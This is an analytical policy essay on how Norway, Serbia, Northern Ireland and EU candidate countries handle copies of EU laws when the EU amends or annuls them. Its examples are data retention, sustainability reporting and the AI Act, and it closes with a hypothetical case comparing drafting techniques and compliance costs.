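Norway's parliament passed its storage law by nine votes on 4 April 2011. The government had wanted companies to keep the records for a year, but the Labour Party and the Conservatives agreed on six months. Police would need a court order to see them.

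The law was due to take effect in April 2012, but the government postponed it to July 2012, then to January 2014, July 2014 and finally July 2015. Money was one reason for the delays. An official committee, which the government had appointed only after the vote, reported that the directive did not settle whether the state or the companies should pay for the storage (Regjeringen (2012)). The trade association IKT-Norge wanted the state to pay, and cited an estimate of 1,170 million kroner (roughly €150 million at the time) if every company built its own storage. According to the Liberal Party, Venstre, the government budgeted 233 million for set-up costs in 2014, then cut this by 110 million when the start slipped again. The government was still promising a plan for sharing the costs that spring.

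Norwegian politicians also knew that the EU might change the directive. The European Commission was planning a revision but kept postponing it. A parliamentary committee's majority said the delay should not matter, because parliament had been changing Norwegian rules on storing and deleting data as well as implementing a directive (Stortinget). By 2014, however, the government was waiting for the Court's ruling before bringing the law into force.

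Within days of the ruling, Prime Minister Erna Solberg's government stopped its work on the law, though NewsInEnglish.no's *Controversial data laws put on ice* (2014) reports that she refused to scrap it outright. Two ministries then asked Graver, a law professor, and Harborg, a lawyer, what changes would make it usable.

Graver and Harborg replied in October 2015 that they doubted any general storage duty could satisfy the European Convention on Human Rights, even though the Norwegian law had stricter rules on police access than the directive. The government had supported its case with little more than general claims and anecdotes. No one had found a reliable way to remove contacts with lawyers, doctors, priests and journalists' sources before the police saw the records.

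Norway eventually chose a narrower law. In June 2021 parliament voted to make internet providers keep a record for 12 months of which subscriber had used which IP address (the number that identifies a connection). According to the government's bill, Regjeringen's *Endringer i ekomloven (lagring av IP-adresser mv.)*, police could use this information only to investigate serious crimes, and it would not show whom a person had contacted. The EU's Court has accepted general storage of IP addresses for fighting serious crime, within limits, so a critique on EDRi's website goes too far in finding the result close to the annulled directive. But the new duty still covers people whom nobody suspects of anything.

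When the government later proposed letting police use IP data to prevent crime as well, the national human rights institution (NIM) objected. Its *Utlevering av IP data til forebygging av alvorlig kriminalitet* (2025) recommended limiting access to cases where police need the data to avert a specific kind of serious offence.

The original storage duty in the 2011 law thus never took effect in Norway. Companies still spent three years not knowing when they might have to start storing data, or who would pay for it. The state lost some administrative work, including detailed storage rules that the telecoms regulator had issued in May 2013.

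### Serbia still stores the records

Serbia copied the directive in its 2010 Law on Electronic Communications and did bring the rules into force. Companies there must keep records for 12 months, twice as long as Norway had planned. For each call, including unanswered ones, the records include the numbers at both ends, the time and length, and the devices and their location.

Serbia's data protection commissioner and ombudsman challenged the 2010 law in the Constitutional Court, according to GISWatch. In June 2013, ten months before the EU ruling, the court struck down parts of it. The constitution protects the secrecy of communications and allows exceptions only for a limited time and with a court decision, but the law had left the conditions to other statutes.

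Serbia's parliament amended the law in 2014 to require a court decision before the authorities can see the records. But it kept the storage duty and deleted its stated purpose. Pisarić and Kalaba (2025) argue in *Data Retention and Criminal Procedure in Serbia* that storing records and looking at them are separate intrusions that each need their own justification, but the amended law justifies only looking at them.

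Parliament had another chance in 2023, when it replaced the whole Law on Electronic Communications. The new law has no data retention provisions of its own. It repeals the old law but keeps the old retention articles in force, for reasons that Pisarić and Kalaba call "inexplicable and legislatively unjustified". Detailed rules issued under the old law also still apply and require companies to give the authorities a technical connection to the stored data.

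The data retention duty affects practically everyone in Serbia who uses a phone or the internet. BDK Advokati's *Data retention* calls it "general and indiscriminate", the EU Court's term for the kind of storage it normally forbids for fighting crime. The commissioner inspected phone companies in 2012 and found that a year of such records intruded seriously on people's privacy. The commissioner and the ombudsman jointly made 14 recommendations. More than a decade later, Pisarić and Kalaba could not say with certainty that the authorities and companies had fully followed them.

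The rules probably survived because police and security services find the records useful with or without an EU directive. Most people whose data the companies store never notice, so few complain. If Serbia joins the EU, its courts will have to apply EU case law, including the ruling that struck down the original directive, and the rules will be much easier to challenge.

### Sustainability reports that most companies no longer owe

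The EU's 2022 directive on corporate sustainability reporting, 2022/2464, requires companies to report how they affect people and the environment, and how climate change and similar risks affect them. They must follow common European standards and have an auditor check the report. The directive originally covered all large companies, as well as small and medium-sized ones listed on a stock exchange. A company counted as large if it exceeded two of three limits: 250 employees, about €50 million in revenue and about €25 million in assets.

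The duty was to apply to companies in stages. Banks, insurers and listed companies with more than 500 employees started with the 2024 financial year. Other large companies were to follow for 2025, and smaller listed ones for 2026.

Norway adopted these rules much faster than it has advanced its AI bill. Parliament passed them in June 2024, and they took effect on 1 November, before the directive was added to the EEA Agreement. Less than four months later, on 26 February 2025, the Commission proposed cutting them back.

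A directive of April 2025, known as "stop-the-clock", gave companies that had not yet started sustainability reporting two more years. It was meant to spare them from reporting for a year or two and then no longer being required to. In February 2026 the EU adopted Directive 2026/470, which permanently limits the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. The law firm Thommessen's *Corporate sustainable reporting directive* (2026) puts the reduction in the number of companies covered at about 90 percent.

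Norway copied the postponement in less than three months. The finance ministry opened a consultation on 11 April 2025, three days before the EU formally adopted the delay, and changed the Norwegian dates on 3 July. It didn't need parliament because the dates were in transitional rules the ministry had issued. Finansdepartementet's *Høring* (2025) explains that Norway could lawfully have kept the earlier dates, but the ministry wanted Norwegian companies to face the same requirements as their EU competitors.

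The permanent cut takes longer because parliament wrote the thresholds into the accounting act. The government presented a bill on 19 June 2026. *Endringer i regnskapsloven mv. (forenkling)* would reduce the number of Norwegian companies covered from about 1,200 to between 120 and 160. The government plans to start the new rules once the EU's directive is in the EEA Agreement, though it may start some of them earlier. The postponement covers only financial years that begin before 2027. If the cut came late, about a thousand companies would have to start collecting data in January 2027 for reports the government no longer wants from them.

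Even an EU member state can benefit from implementing a directive late. The Netherlands had not yet implemented the 2022 directive when the cut took effect in March 2026, according to JD Supra's *Sustainability Omnibus Enters Into Force On 18 March 2026* (2026), so it only had to amend a draft. Norway had already legislated, at a time when it had no binding deadline under the EEA Agreement, and then had to amend its law.

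### What Norwegian companies had already spent

The Norwegian government has not published a total for what companies wasted on preparing to report. Its savings estimates are based on a Danish study, which put the average company's costs at just under 4.2 million kroner to set up reporting and 3.5 million a year after that. After allowing for the EU's simpler reporting standards, the government calculates that companies released from the reporting duty would save about 2.3 billion kroner a year (roughly €200 million). Those that had never reported would also avoid about 2.6 billion kroner in set-up costs.

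The second figure overstates what companies can still save, because many had already spent money they can't get back on preparations. In its 2025 consultation, Finansdepartementet acknowledged that companies would have studied the standards and built routines for gathering information from their own staff and business partners.

About 40 companies have lost more. They started reporting for the 2024 financial year but are too small for the new rules, and the ministry plans to exempt them for 2026. If the Danish averages held for them, they would have spent about 170 million kroner on setting up and another 140 million on each year's reports. These figures are rough because the Danish study also covered companies that had less to report.

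Some of the work is still useful. A company that has mapped its suppliers may manage its risks better, and its bank may still ask for the information. The ministry expects many companies to report voluntarily, using simpler standards and often without an auditor.

However, the public will find it harder to compare companies. EU legislators defended the new limits by arguing that the largest companies have the greatest impact. The Norwegian ministry disagrees in part, because a company's number of employees is a poor indicator of how much it pollutes. A smelter with 400 workers may do more damage than a consultancy with 4,000, but only the consultancy might still have to report.

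Public bodies have changed their plans too. The ministry had wanted the equality and anti-discrimination ombud to follow up the companies' reports. The ombud replied that it would need new expertise and more money, because the draft standard on companies' own workers alone contained 16 requirements and 41 detailed instructions. The ministry has dropped the idea for now. Auditors had expected a new market for checking the reports, but they will now have fewer customers.

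### Which copies were easiest to undo?

| Copy | How far it had got | What the government did | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's 2011 storage law | Passed but not started | Stopped preparing for it | A narrower duty, passed in 2021 |
| Serbia's 2010 storage rules | In daily use | Tightened access to the records | The general storage duty |
| Norway's reporting dates | Most companies had not started | Changed the ministry's own rules | A two-year delay |
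| Norway's reporting thresholds | About 40 companies had reported but are now too small | Sent parliament a bill | A duty for 120 to 160 companies |

Norway's storage law was the easiest to undo because the government never set a final start date, so nobody had begun to depend on it. Serbia's rules were the hardest to undo because Serbian companies had been storing records for the authorities for years by the time the EU's Court ruled.

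Governments do not always undo costly rules faster than rules that violate rights. Norway stopped its storage law within days but took months to postpone the reporting duty. Still, the two kinds of rule put different pressure on a government. A company that must pay for a report knows its costs and has a trade association to complain for it, while a phone user rarely knows that a record exists. That is why two public watchdogs had to bring the case in Serbia.

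The reason for the EU's change also matters legally. If the EU cuts a rule to save money, another country can keep the old version and be stricter, which Norwegian investors might even have preferred. But keeping a copy of a rule that a court annulled for violating fundamental rights may mean continuing the violation. Serbia therefore had a stronger reason to act than Norway, but has done less.

### Where the comparison with AI law fails

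The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties but has not abolished them, so a Norwegian company that has already checked the data behind its hiring software will still need most of that work in December 2027. By contrast, many of the companies that prepared sustainability reports will never have to publish one.

Companies that export to the EU must also meet the AI Act's product rules, whatever their own country does. A Serbian phone company, by contrast, stores its customers' records only because Serbian law requires it to. Sustainability reporting falls between these two cases, because a company that doesn't have to report may still have to answer questions from a large EU customer.

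Data retention is closer to the parts of the AI Act that concern the state. The Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for serious cases such as the search for a missing person. If the EU's Court narrowed those exceptions, police in every member state would have to follow the ruling. Police in a country with a copy of the Act could keep using the wider exceptions until their own parliament or courts intervened. A force that had already bought the cameras would have strong reason to defend their use, much as investigators defend the use of phone records.

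## Legal drafting choices and who pays for a change

Norway could quickly change its sustainability reporting dates because they were in ministry rules, but not its thresholds, which were in an act of parliament. Drafters who copy an EU law into national law therefore help decide, years ahead, who will bear the cost when the EU changes that law.

They have eight main techniques, which they can combine. The table shows what happens under each one if the national parliament does nothing.

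| Technique | EU postpones a duty | EU adds a ban | How the country catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word copy | Old date stays | No ban | New act, easy to draft |
| Adapted substance | National date stays | No ban, unless national law already has one | New act, harder to draft |
| Fixed reference | Old date stays | No ban | New act, perhaps one line long |
| Moving reference | New date applies at once | Ban applies at once | Automatically |
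| Power for ministers | Old date stays until the minister acts | No ban until the minister acts | Decree |
| Start dates tied to the EU's | New date applies at once | No ban | New act for anything except dates |
| Review or expiry clause | Old date stays until the review or expiry | No ban until then | New act, at a set time |
| Stand-by law | Nothing has started yet | No ban before accession | EU law applies on accession |

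### Copying the text or its substance

If a country copies the AI Act word for word into national law, updating the copy is nearly mechanical, because the EU writes its amendments as instructions for particular articles. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text, contains more than forty such instructions for the AI Act. One replaces point 14 of Article 3, the definition of a safety component. A country that kept the EU's numbering can follow most of them line by line, though its parliament still has to pass the changes.

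Some changes to the AI Act rely on other EU laws. The new ban on AI-made child sexual abuse material takes its definition from a 2011 EU directive, so a country that copies the ban also needs to copy that definition or write its own.

When the country joins the EU, parliament also has to repeal its copy of the AI Act, because the EU's Court of Justice has held since 1973 that a member state must not disguise an EU rule as a national one.

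Drafters can instead use what Krivokapić and Muftić call "pre-formulation", writing the EU's duties in the country's own legal terms and putting them where local judges would look for them. For example, a rule that a person must be able to overrule hiring software could go into the employment code. But when the EU amends an article, the ministry has no matching article to replace and must work out which national rules the change affects. Foreign companies and EU officials will also find it harder to tell whether the national law still matches the EU's. Krivokapić and Muftić warn that a government could use that obscurity to weaken people's rights.

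### Referring to the EU's text

A fixed reference can be a single sentence that applies the AI Act as it stood on, say, 1 August 2024. Parliament knows exactly what it is voting for and can adopt later EU amendments by changing the date. The EEA Joint Committee does much the same when it adds a specific version of a law to the EEA Agreement.

But a fixed reference can be awkward to use. A company looking for its duties will usually find the EU's current text before the version that binds it. The AI Act also relies on other EU laws, such as the GDPR, so the drafters have to decide whether to freeze those as well.

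A moving reference adopts the EU's law along with any later amendments, so every change takes effect without a national vote. Northern Ireland has had a moving reference for years.

### How Northern Ireland follows EU amendments

After Brexit, Northern Ireland kept many EU rules on goods so that trade could cross the land border with Ireland without checks. The Windsor Framework, a 2023 agreement between the UK and the EU that revised this arrangement, lists these rules. When the EU amends or replaces one of them, the new version applies in Northern Ireland under Article 13(3).

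The AI Omnibus came under this rule in summer 2026. Most of it has no effect in Northern Ireland, but one article changes the EU's machinery law, which applies there because it replaced a 2006 directive on the list. The moving reference therefore brought in a mandate for AI requirements that the Commission had not yet written.

The UK can stop an amendment through the "Stormont Brake". The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Inquiry into Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets out the conditions. At least 30 of the Assembly's 90 members, from two or more parties, must request the brake. The amendment must differ significantly from the old law and be likely to have a significant and lasting impact on everyday life in Northern Ireland. The UK government must then notify the EU within two months of the amendment's publication. If it does, the old version continues to apply, so the moving reference to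 that law becomes fixed.

An Assembly committee spent August examining the machinery change. Its online survey was open for ten days and received no responses, although the UK's data protection regulator replied by email. The committee concluded that the change met neither condition, and no request for the brake had arrived by the 10 September deadline.

Using the brake would probably have hurt local manufacturers. The Cabinet Office (2026), a UK government department, told the committee that manufacturers would still have to meet the EU's requirements to sell in the EU. They might also struggle to get the CE mark, which machinery needs even for sale in Northern Ireland.

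A moving reference covers only the laws on its list and their successors. When the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, only six of its articles fell under the rule that automatically applies EU changes in Northern Ireland, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*. Those six amended older laws on products such as cars, tractors and trains. The rest was new law, which needs a joint decision by the UK and the EU. In November 2025, a British minister told parliament in a written answer that the EU had proposed applying the Act in Northern Ireland "to a limited extent" (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). Under the *Northern Ireland Act 1998*, ministers may not normally agree to such an addition unless the Assembly votes for it. Similarly, a candidate country that had adopted moving references to all the EU's digital laws in 2020 would have received every change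 to the GDPR but not the AI Act.

The constitutional objection to a moving reference is that parliament hands part of its power to a legislature its voters do not elect. Northern Ireland elects no members of the European Parliament and the UK has no vote in the Council, yet these two bodies can change the machinery rules that apply there. The objection is stronger when a rule carries penalties, because a company could be fined for breaching a duty that no politician in its country voted for.

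Defenders can reply that elected politicians agreed to the arrangement and can end it. The Assembly votes every four or eight years on whether to keep the EU's rules on goods, and in December 2024 it kept them by 48 votes to 36. That month, the DCU Brexit Institute (2024) wrote that the complaint of undemocratic rule "rings hollow" and is really a demand for a minority veto. This is a fair defence of the arrangement as a whole, but it is less convincing for a single amendment, which the Assembly cannot rewrite and can block only under narrow conditions.

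A candidate country would face the same objection. It would also face a practical difficulty, because the EU does not publish official Serbian or Ukrainian versions of its amendments. A moving reference could therefore bind people to a text they cannot read. Krivokapić and Muftić say references to EU law are rare and hard to apply, partly because of national constitutions.

### Leaving room to adjust

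Parliament can let a minister update the law by decree, which is faster than passing an act and keeps the decision in the country. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Legislation to implement the Windsor Framework*, the UK government took a wide power of this kind in 2024, when regulations allowed its ministers to do anything a Northern Ireland minister could do to implement the Framework.

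The objection to this power is that it lets the government make law in place of parliament and choose which EU changes to copy. A minister close to industry could adopt every postponement within a week but delay each new ban. Parliament can reduce this risk by limiting the power to dates and technical lists, or by keeping a veto, as the European Parliament and the Council do over the Commission's delegated acts.

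A law can use a moving reference to EU law only for its start date. For example, it might say that the duties for hiring software begin on the day they begin in the EU. Parliament still controls what the duties are, and companies at home and in the EU start at the same time. But if the EU postpones its date, job applicants at home also wait longer for protection.

Review clauses are cheaper but weaker. They oblige a government to examine the law by a certain date, for instance six months after an EU amendment, but not to change it. An expiry clause is stronger because the law lapses unless parliament renews it. The Assembly's vote works somewhat like this, since rejecting the EU's rules would end them two years later. For an AI law, the danger is that a divided parliament misses the deadline and people lose their rights by accident.

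A stand-by law avoids most of these problems by taking effect only on the day of accession. The government can take its time revising it because nobody has to comply yet. It can also be short, since it mainly needs to name authorities, set penalties and repeal conflicting rules. But people go without its protection until accession, and it never takes effect if the country doesn't join.

### Advice for countries waiting to join

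Krivokapić and Muftić wrote their June 2026 paper for the SHARE Foundation because candidate countries have to choose among these techniques without an official EU method for aligning with regulations. The EU has not told them whether a government should imitate the Commission's role in the meantime. EU workshops have discussed the problem but have not yet produced practical guidance.

That same month, the European Commission (2026) held one such workshop to prepare candidates to apply the Digital Markets Act from their first day as members. The Act is the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, and the Commission enforces it almost alone. By Krivokapić and Muftić's reasoning, that makes it one of the laws candidates least need to prepare for.

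They sort the EU's digital laws by who enforces them:

- **National authorities.** These enforce the GDPR and the general rules on product checks. Candidates should adopt such laws in full through national legislation, however far off accession is, because other digital laws depend on them.
- **National authorities and the Commission together.** The AI Act and the Digital Services Act belong here. A country close to joining should use stand-by laws and prepare its institutions. One with a long wait should first find the gaps in its law and set up authorities, then pass a temporary framework.
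- **The Commission almost alone.** For laws such as the Digital Markets Act, a country close to joining needs only minimal changes. One with a long wait might adjust some of its existing laws.

They treat certain security laws separately, such as the one on the resilience of banks' computer systems. These laws bring immediate domestic benefits, so candidate countries should adopt them regardless of their accession date.

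The best approach depends largely on when a country expects to join the EU. Montenegro and Albania are close enough to joining to rely on stand-by laws. Serbia, North Macedonia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Kosovo may wait a decade or more, so Krivokapić and Muftić suggest temporary laws for the duties that matter most at home. Ukraine and Moldova are in between and should adopt the most urgent parts early while preparing their institutions.

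This advice works well for an EU law that stays the same. Krivokapić and Muftić published only weeks after the EU agreed on the AI Omnibus. They weigh who enforces a law, how much it matters to the country and when the country may join, but not how likely the EU is to amend it. As a result, they make their strongest recommendation, full early adoption, for the GDPR while the EU is renegotiating it. They also don't say how a temporary AI law should keep up with later EU changes.

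Krivokapić and Muftić come closest to addressing the problem when they propose agreements between the EU and Western Balkan countries that would include "dynamic regulatory alignment", but they don't explain how it would work. They want a monitoring body to give early warning when a candidate departs from EU law, but a candidate would also need warning of the EU's next amendment. Much of their advice still holds up, because temporary laws are easier to replace than permanent ones and a trained regulator is useful under any version of the AI Act.

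### One hiring program under three laws

Corvania, an invented candidate country, expects to join the EU in 2032. In early August 2026, a local firm launches a program that ranks job applicants and sells it to Corvanian employers. A firm in Austria launches a similar program there the same week.

Corvania's parliament could have passed one of three laws: a copy of the 2024 AI Act with its original dates, a law with a moving reference to the Act, or a stand-by law.

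| | 2024 text and dates | Moving reference | Stand-by law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules start | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | On accession |
| Firm's cost before the EU's start date | About €39,000 | None required | None required |
| Applicant rejected in spring 2027 | High-risk protections | None of these | None of these |
| Applicant rejected by the same program in 2029 | High-risk protections | None, unless the design has changed significantly | None |
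| Software that reads emotions in job interviews | Banned, with exceptions | Banned, with exceptions | Not banned by AI law |

The cost estimate comes from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Commission. They estimated what a company would spend each year to meet five requirements for an AI system worth €170,000. The requirements cover training data, documentation, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. The total of €29,277 consists of:

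- €10,977 for about 343 hours of staff time at €32 an hour
- €12,800 for part-time specialists
- €5,000 for security testing
- €500 for other purchases

Over 16 months this comes to about €39,000.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the same study to reach much larger figures. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* also put the cost for a smaller company with a high-risk system at up to €400,000. CEPS, the think tank that led the original study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the €31 billion figure wrongly applied the yearly cost to all AI spending, when the study assumed that only about 10 percent of systems would be high-risk. The full cost would also apply only to companies that met none of the requirements already. After allowing for existing good practice, Renda and colleagues put the yearly cost at €18,629,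 or about €25,000 over 16 months.

Other criticism suggests the estimate is too low. Most experts at the study's own workshop thought €32 an hour was less than AI specialists earn, though a Corvanian firm might pay less than one in Vienna. Intellera's *The AI Act* (2022) modelled a company with 150 employees and questioned the assumption that costs rise in proportion to the value of the AI market. The estimate is also based on requirements in a 2020 Commission white paper, which differ from those in the final Act.

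The biggest dispute concerns the quality management system, a set of written procedures that every provider of high-risk AI must have. Renda and colleagues estimated that a company without one would pay between €193,000 and €330,050 to set it up and have one product assessed. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff told a reporter they had left this cost out because most companies making AI already had such systems. That may be true of a medical device maker, but it is less likely to be true of a start-up selling hiring software.

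The Corvanian firm could assess its own program and save the outside assessor's fees, but it would still need the quality system, which the study estimates would cost roughly €80,000 to €160,000 just to set up. The law with the 2024 dates would make the firm pay this 16 months earlier but would not increase the amount. If the firm also hired a full-time compliance officer at the study's rate of €62,400 a year, those 16 months would cost another €83,200. The €39,000 figure is therefore reasonable for a firm that already has a quality system but too low for one that doesn't.

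The gap with the Austrian firm could also last much longer than 16 months. Because the Austrian program was on the market before December 2027, EU law exempts it until its design changes significantly. Until then, the Corvanian firm would go on paying about €29,300 a year to meet duties that its competitor doesn't have in Austria. If the Austrian firm also sold in Corvania, it would have to follow Corvanian law there. So if the Corvanian regulator treats foreign companies as strictly as local ones, the Corvanian firm's disadvantage is greatest when it looks for investors or tries to expand abroad.

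For job applicants, the law with the 2024 dates is the best of the three, at least on paper. Employers would have to tell them about the program, and the Act's rules on data quality and human oversight would apply. If the program ranked 20,000 people during the 16 months, the €39,000 would come to about €2 per person. Applicants would benefit little, however, if Corvania's regulator had no staff or could not judge the firm's checks without finished European standards.

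Under the moving reference, applicants wait as long as people in the EU do, and Corvania adopts the exemption for older programs along with the new dates. The German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky warned in Tech Policy Press' *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that the delay gives companies a reason to sell risky systems before the rules start. Companies would have the same incentive in Corvania under the moving reference. The firm would still have some costs, because until late July 2026 it had to prepare for rules that might have started in August.

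The stand-by law costs the firm least and leaves applicants to rely on existing employment and data protection law until 2032. The firm may then face high compliance costs. The EU exempts systems that were on the EU market before December 2027, but this program was on sale only in Corvania. Unless the accession treaty extended the exemption, the firm might have to meet every duty on the day Corvania joined.

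### The same laws when the EU adds a ban

Another Corvanian company makes a photo-editing app. Users can make it produce realistic sexual images of people they know, and the company has done little to prevent this. From 2 December 2026 nobody may sell such an app in the EU without adequate safeguards.

Under the moving reference, the ban starts in Corvania the same day, and the company has to build safeguards or withdraw the app. Under the law with the 2024 text, it can keep selling the app there until parliament passes an amendment, and under the stand-by law until accession, unless another Corvanian law stops it.

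For companies that sell only at home, the ranking of the three options partly reverses. The 2024 text was the most expensive for the hiring firm but costs the app maker nothing. The moving reference gave the hiring firm the same start date as its competitors, but it is the only option that forces the app maker to act. The stand-by law is the easiest on companies in both cases. If the app maker has customers in the EU, it needs the safeguards for them anyway, so it saves much less.

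People affected by AI would also rank the laws differently. The 2024 text gave a job applicant the most protection, but it does not protect her if a colleague uses the app to make a sexual image of her. She could report the colleague if Corvania's criminal law covers such images, but the company might not have to change the app. The moving reference now protects her best, although it delayed her protection against unfair hiring software.

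The moving reference requires the least work from parliament for both the postponement and the ban, but the constitutional objection is stronger for the ban. A postponement only relieves companies of a duty temporarily, whereas the ban exposes them to fines under a rule that Corvania's parliament never debated, even if few of its members would have voted against it.

If Corvania tied only its start dates to the EU's, the public would have the least protection, because the postponement would apply automatically and the ban would not. Corvania could instead use a moving reference for the bans and set its own dates for the high-risk duties. Applicants and people in faked images would then have the most protection, while the hiring firm would pay its €39,000 and the app maker would need safeguards.
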